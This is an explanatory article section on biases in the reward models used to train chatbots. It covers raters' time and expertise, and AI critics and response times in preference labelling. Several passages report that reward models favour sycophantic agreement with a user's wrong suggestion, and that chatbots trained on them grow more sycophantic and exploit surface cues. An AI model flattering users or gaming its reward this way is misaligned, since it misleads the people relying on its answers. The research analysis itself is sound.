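In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many open reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, the recorded choice favoured it 65.5% of the time. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared the choices of reward models and other AI judges with those of three people per pair. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version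 60.1% of the time.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The features had a mild negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and a positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The models disagreed with people most on vagueness and jargon, more than half the time, and least on structure, on about 15% of pairs. The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% is therefore not due to the models alone, because the two figures come from different pairs and people also liked most of the structured rewrites.

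Not all newer reward models favour long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including one that led a standard ranking. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics questions with correct ones that were either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones did worse when it was long, because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length.

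Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several surface cues that tend to occur together, so correcting for length alone leads the chatbot to exploit the others. In an experiment it describes, balancing the training data for length made a reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

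### Confidence and agreement with the user

Raters notice fewer errors in assertive answers, and today's reward models also favor assertive answers. Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A small penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, since a direct correct answer is more useful. The penalty does harm when it is large enough to put a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. In the deposit example, the penalty would lower answer B's score for suggesting that the tenant check the local rules.

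Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user, a bias called sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the text. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the models less likely to favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

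Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' choices produce this bias. For each pair with one answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the mistake, let P be the probability that raters prefer the one that agrees. Their measure of bias is:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly, the reward model will on average score agreement higher whenever B is above zero, even with unlimited data. Lightly training the chatbot to maximize that reward then makes it more sycophantic.

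B can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where its mistake is obvious. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09, so the average reward slightly favours correction. Errors that nearly every rater catches can therefore offset a mild bias on errors that most of them miss.

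Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a large set of prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because those answers sound kinder, or because the raters share the user's misconception. More time to check could correct a misconception, but it would do less to change a preference for kind answers. Shapira and colleagues don't establish which reason matters more.

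Most of these studies don't connect a bias to raters' time or pay. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 test finished reward models, often trained on a mixture of datasets, and don't report how much time the original raters had. The biases could come from hurried raters or from unhurried raters with the same preferences.

AI labels can produce the same bias without human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which was given Anthropic's written principles for Claude as a guide. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it. Because the reward model scored answers on separate, named criteria, the researchers could see the reward for sycophancy and replace it with a penalty. Models trained with the penalty were less easily swayed by users' opinions.

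### Can a reward model judge better than its raters?

A reward model can be more accurate than the raters it learns from if their errors are independent. If each rater had an 82% chance of identifying the better summary in every pair, a reward model that learned what most of them would choose would be right every time, although it would match any one rater's choice only 82% of the time.

Reward models also have knowledge that raters didn't supply, because they start out as language models trained on a huge amount of text. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues edited summaries to swap the roles of the people in them. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time, and the smaller one did so 92.9% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the larger model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as raters agreed with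 each other (66.9%). This agreement rate doesn't show whether the model was as good as a rater or better, because the raters' choices contained errors.

Even when a reward model has the information to identify the correct answer, the labels determine how much correctness raises the score. The raters described earlier check 30% of the time and otherwise choose the more polished answer. When two answers are equally polished, raters who don't check have to guess, so the correct answer wins 65% of the time. When the wrong answer is more polished, the wrong answer wins 70% of the time. A reward model with every relevant fact could learn both patterns, and it would then raise an answer's score somewhat for being correct and more for being polished.

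Fein and colleagues' results on sycophancy look similar. Their reward models picked the right answer when they saw the question alone, so they had the necessary knowledge, but a wrong suggestion from the user often changed the ranking. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were worse than people in another way, giving high scores to vague or jargon-filled answers that most people rejected.

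A lab may not notice such a problem, because it usually tests a reward model on comparisons from the same raters that it left out of training. On pairs where the wrong answer is more polished, a reward model that always chose the polished answer would match 70% of these raters' labels, while one that always chose the correct answer would match 30% and look much worse. Ziegler and colleagues warned about a similar problem with testing the chatbot. If the raters who trained it also evaluate it, a good result shows that it has learned to please them, whether or not its answers are good.

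## What more time, expert raters and AI assistance change

Extra time is worth paying for when raters can use it to find what a quick reading misses. When hurried raters make mostly random errors, a lab often gets better value from many quick judgments.

### Thirty minutes of rater time

Suppose a lab can spend 30 rater-minutes on one pair of answers. It could collect ten 3-minute judgments or three 10-minute ones, then take the majority choice and settle ties by tossing a coin. If a rater with 10 minutes is right 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time. The table shows how ten raters with 3 minutes each would do.

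| One hurried rater is right | Majority of ten hurried raters is right | Majority of three careful raters is right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 90% |
| 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 65% | 83% | 90% |
| 30% | 10% | 90% |

Many hurried ratings are better than fewer careful ones if hurried raters err independently and are right more than about 70% of the time. The last row resembles the deposit question. Nobody can find and read the statute in 3 minutes, so if 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer because it names one, the majority of ten raters will usually be wrong too.

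Most datasets mix ordinary pairs with pairs that have a hidden error. If hurried raters are right on 75% of the ordinary pairs and 30% of the others, the careful raters are more accurate overall once more than about one pair in 15 has a hidden error.

The lab could also use the 30 minutes to label ten different pairs. If errors are random, the value of a label is roughly proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is the rater's accuracy. By this measure, ten hurried labels are worth more than three careful ones if hurried raters are right more than 66% of the time.

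### Repeating labels and checking them

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) trained models on either 12,000 examples with one label each or 4,000 examples with three labels each, so both sets used 12,000 labels. The larger set gave higher scores on all four language tasks and with all three models they tried. On detecting offensive language, for instance, the average score was 81.5 with the larger set and 80.4 with the smaller one.

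They also tried labelling 10,000 examples once, then buying two more labels for the 1,000 that were hardest for a model to fit. This scored 81.6 on the same task, so a lab that wants second opinions should probably choose which examples to buy them for. The experiment is good evidence against routinely labelling every example three times, but it didn't test slower work, the extra labels came from the same pool as the first ones, and none of the tasks was a preference comparison.

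Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to testing the effect of raters' care. They had the same raters check three similar sets of existing preference pairs, gave them different help with each set, and used the results to improve a reward model.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
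| The same, plus AI-written criteria for each pair | 72.1 |
| The full checking rules, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Under the full rules, raters had to search the web when a task needed fact-checking and have an AI model run any code. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from looking at the answers alone could be noise. The 3.2-point gain is too large to explain that way, but it combines the effects of extra effort, better instructions, search and AI help.

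Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to check and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. To save time, AI models had already labeled many of the answers as correct or incorrect. Fewer than 20 raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

By contrast, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the original training data brought almost no improvement. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. AI models had filtered most of those pairs, using the human judgments as examples, so the result supports careful curation but doesn't show that people must check every pair.

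### Getting more from an answer the rater has read

Raters who have read two long answers usually know more about them than they can express by choosing one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to choose the better answer and also to mark passages they liked or disliked and say why. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 36 seconds more than a plain comparison.

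A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In human comparisons, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on the plain choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The experiment was small, with 277 marked answers, test comparisons on 40 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter model.

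The method gets more from each minute of reading, but it can't record mistakes the rater misses. Raters had the source document, which made some mistakes easier to find than the wrong number of days in the deposit example.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having raters pick the best of several answers when human labels are scarce. The paper suggests a knockout tournament and says it takes log₂ N comparisons for N answers, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight answers takes seven comparisons. Choosing among eight images may still be quick, but reading eight 500-word answers takes almost 17 minutes.

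### Experts and general raters on the same answers

Experts can notice errors that general raters miss, but they cost more. Suppose an expert costs $90 an hour and a general rater $15, and both spend the same time on each comparison. By the measure for random errors, one label from an expert who is right 90% of the time is worth about seven from a general rater who is right 65% of the time, or four from one who is right 70% of the time. At six times the price, the expert is slightly better value in the first case and worse in the second. This calculation doesn't account for mistakes that general raters share.

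In MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two general online workers and two screened experts judged every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that both experts chose one answer and both general workers chose the other in about 265 comparisons. That is 9.2% of the 2,885 comparisons in which the two raters within each group agreed, but only 2.5% of the whole dataset.

The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, far more often than there was a clear split between the groups. Jha didn't establish who was right in the 265 cases. An expert may have caught an error or cared more about something that general users don't mind.

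When Jha ranked the six chatbots in the dataset, expert and general raters produced the same order. Jha estimates that with ten chatbots, changing the raters would have an 86% chance of changing the rank of at least one. Jha expects the choice of raters to matter more for reward models, because they learn from individual labels, but did not train one to test this.

The gap between experts and online workers can be wider on work that needs trained judgment. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one online worker credited it with validating the other person's feelings or showing understanding. Because one worker was enough to count, 48% overstates how often the typical worker disagreed with the experts.

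AI judges sometimes agree with experts more closely than online workers do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), agreement with experts on a summary's consistency was −0.35 for online workers and 0.65 for Google's Gemma 3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a test on 20 texts, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that language models agreed with trained coders more than online workers did.

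The three AI judges that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed more with the general raters than with the expert raters, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A lab therefore can't assume that an AI judge is a cheap substitute for expert raters without first comparing the two on its own kind of task.

### How recent datasets used experts

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is one of the largest public collections of preferences from specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples, each with three to five independent raters. Scale AI recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and people with software engineering experience for code. A second vendor, Translated, supplied fluent speakers for 13 languages other than English. Nearly half the samples were general tasks, which had lower entry requirements for raters.

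Raters wrote one or two sentences to justify each choice. The researchers encouraged them to search the web but banned AI tools. A typical conversation with its two answers was about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, which takes roughly four minutes to read. With at least three raters per sample, reading alone would have taken about 8,500 hours.

Agreement was very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments per sample that agreed most closely, and dropped samples where even those were far apart. This filter removes careless judgments, but it can also remove the judgment of the only rater who looked something up. Agreement was just as high on general tasks as on science and code, so the high agreement isn't evidence that the specialists judged better.

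Liu and colleagues trained the same reward model on HelpSteer3 and on each of about 40 other public datasets. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 68.2 on average, close to the 68.7 for one trained on a collection of about 700,000 pairs. The model trained on 100,000 votes from visitors to the Chatbot Arena website scored only 61.7 overall, but it predicted ordinary people's preferences better than any of the others. Fast, cheap votes may therefore suit a lab that wants to know what users like. Since the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, the scores don't isolate the effect of expertise.

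Some smaller projects allowed much more time. For *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional raters with bachelor's degrees each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about 12 minutes per comparison and 4 minutes per pair of answers. The raters could use any tool to check facts, and two people labelled each prompt independently and then discussed any differences.

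In *OSReward* (2026), six computer science graduate students judged recordings of AI agents operating computers. They first tried out the software, then wrote a reason for each verdict, partly to discourage snap judgments. Three raters judged each recording, senior reviewers settled disputes, and the work took about 800 hours.

In *EditScore* (2025), a paper on image editing, pairs of experts discussed each sample. In a controlled comparison, this raised agreement on one criterion by about 12% over independent labelling. Discussion may let one expert point out an error that the other missed, but agreement will also rise if one expert merely persuades the other.

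### Writing the criteria once

A lawyer who writes a rubric looks up the deposit statute once, and other people or AI models can then use the rubric to score any number of answers. If writing the rubric takes 4 hours and checking one pair of answers from scratch takes 15 minutes, the rubric takes as much of the lawyer's time as 16 comparisons. That would waste time if there were only one pair to check, but save time for a lab that trains its chatbot on hundreds of attempts at the same prompt.

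The score depends on the weights as well as the criteria. Suppose the lawyer lists four points: the correct number of days, the exceptions, a real statute and clear wording. An answer that gets only the number of days wrong scores 75% if all four points count equally, but 38% if the number of days counts five times as much as each of the others.

A rubric can also miss errors its writer didn't foresee. An answer could meet all four points and still wrongly tell the tenant to withhold the last month's rent. The lawyer could add a rule against any other false claim, but then someone would have to check every claim, which is the work the rubric was meant to save.

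AI models can draft criteria cheaply. They wrote the criteria in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and people who reviewed a sample rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average. Data from raters who had these criteria improved the reward model by 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 for data from raters without them. This is weak evidence that the criteria helped, because the sets already differed by up to 0.6 points.

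Rubric writers can face time pressure too. In a version of Dzieza's interviews on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a worker recalls spending several 16-hour days creating documents for an imaginary company. Another team then used the documents to find tasks that a model would fail and to write rubrics for them. If a hurried expert leaves an important point out of a rubric, every answer scored with that rubric is scored without it.

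### AI critics for code

OpenAI tested whether an AI critic could help its raters find errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to quote parts of an answer and explain what was wrong with them.

To create errors with known locations, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Raters then compared critiques without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

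The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique, far longer than the limits that commercial raters describe. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the AI critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

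The models also reported more trivial complaints and more nonexistent bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, but added new ones less often.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, in 24% of cases a second rater who saw the critique agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

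The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't mean that the critic made raters four times as good at finding errors. If CriticGPT flagged half of all the answers, for example, raters would have confirmed problems in 12% of the full set. The critic was still useful for deciding which answers to check again, even though most of the training data it reviewed was not code. The researchers did not test whether its help led to a better chatbot, and they warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

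### When raters follow the assistant

Newer results suggest that people and AI models can do better together than either does alone. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-checked pairs in four ways and measured how often each method matched the original labels.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
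| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The combination helped more on objective questions, where there was something to look up or run. However, the test measures agreement with the original labels, some of which may be wrong. The people who made those labels had also used AI tools, so the test favours methods that involve AI.

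A rater who is short of time may accept the assistant's view without checking it. CriticGPT's usual setting produced about four comments per answer. A rater with 5 minutes for two 500-word answers has 50 seconds left after reading them, which isn't enough to check even one comment that takes a minute. An assistant can save time by pointing to the one claim out of 20 that needs checking, but only if the rater has time to check it.

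When raters copy an AI assistant, their labels can become more accurate but harder to correct. Suppose raters alone are right 70% of the time and the assistant is right 85% of the time. If every rater follows the assistant, accuracy rises to 85%, but taking a majority vote of three raters doesn't raise it further because they all make the same mistakes. The reward model is then trained on those mistakes as if the raters had agreed on them independently.

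An assistant's advice can also depend on things that should be irrelevant. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three AI judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons. A vendor could run the assistant in both orders and withhold any advice that changed. It could also measure how often raters accept bad advice by showing them some critiques it knows to be false, much like gold questions.

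### What response times can reveal

Researchers have also tried to learn more from each choice by recording how long it took. People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they find the options close. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence over time t:

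evidence = (r(A) − r(B)) × t + random noise

The person chooses A when the evidence reaches +1/2 and B when it reaches −1/2. A larger gap between the scores of A and B pushes the evidence towards one of these limits faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that if response times are ignored, this model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Gap between scores | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
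|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33% |

Choices alone barely distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 6, because nearly everyone picks A in both cases. The average time falls by almost half. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model gives:

gap = average choice / (2 × average decision time)

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which adding response times to choices made learning substantially more data-efficient. A lab could in principle get this benefit without extra work from raters.

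*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tried a more cautious method. It used only the order of response times within a group, such as all the comparisons by one rater, because some people are always slower than others. With simulated times, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match a standard reward model.

Using real response times from MultiPref to estimate the strength of raters' preferences didn't work. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this was because raters also had to give reasons and score several qualities, which added time unrelated to preference strength. Agreement among the four raters was a better guide, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. However, a lab must pay several raters per comparison to measure agreement.

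Long answers make response times hard to interpret even without extra questions. For two 500-word answers, a 10% difference in reading time is about 25 seconds, which could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in decision time. Some versions of the drift-diffusion model allow for reading time, but looking up a fact is a bigger problem. A rater who spends 9 minutes finding a relevant statute may end up certain that answer B is better, while one who likes answer A's confident tone may choose it in seconds. A method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences would give more weight to the rater who didn't check.

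Time limits and piece rates add to the distortion. Under a strict limit, difficult comparisons end when the time runs out, whatever the rater thinks of the answers. Under a piece rate, raters have a reason to settle for less evidence. If they choose when the evidence reaches ±1/4 instead of ±1/2 and the lab doesn't adjust for this, the formula doubles the estimated gap between the answers, even though the raters are making more mistakes. Comparing each choice only with the same rater's other choices would correct for a steady habit of rushing, but not for rushing only when the queue is nearly empty or a deadline is close. It also can't recover the minutes raters work with the timer off.
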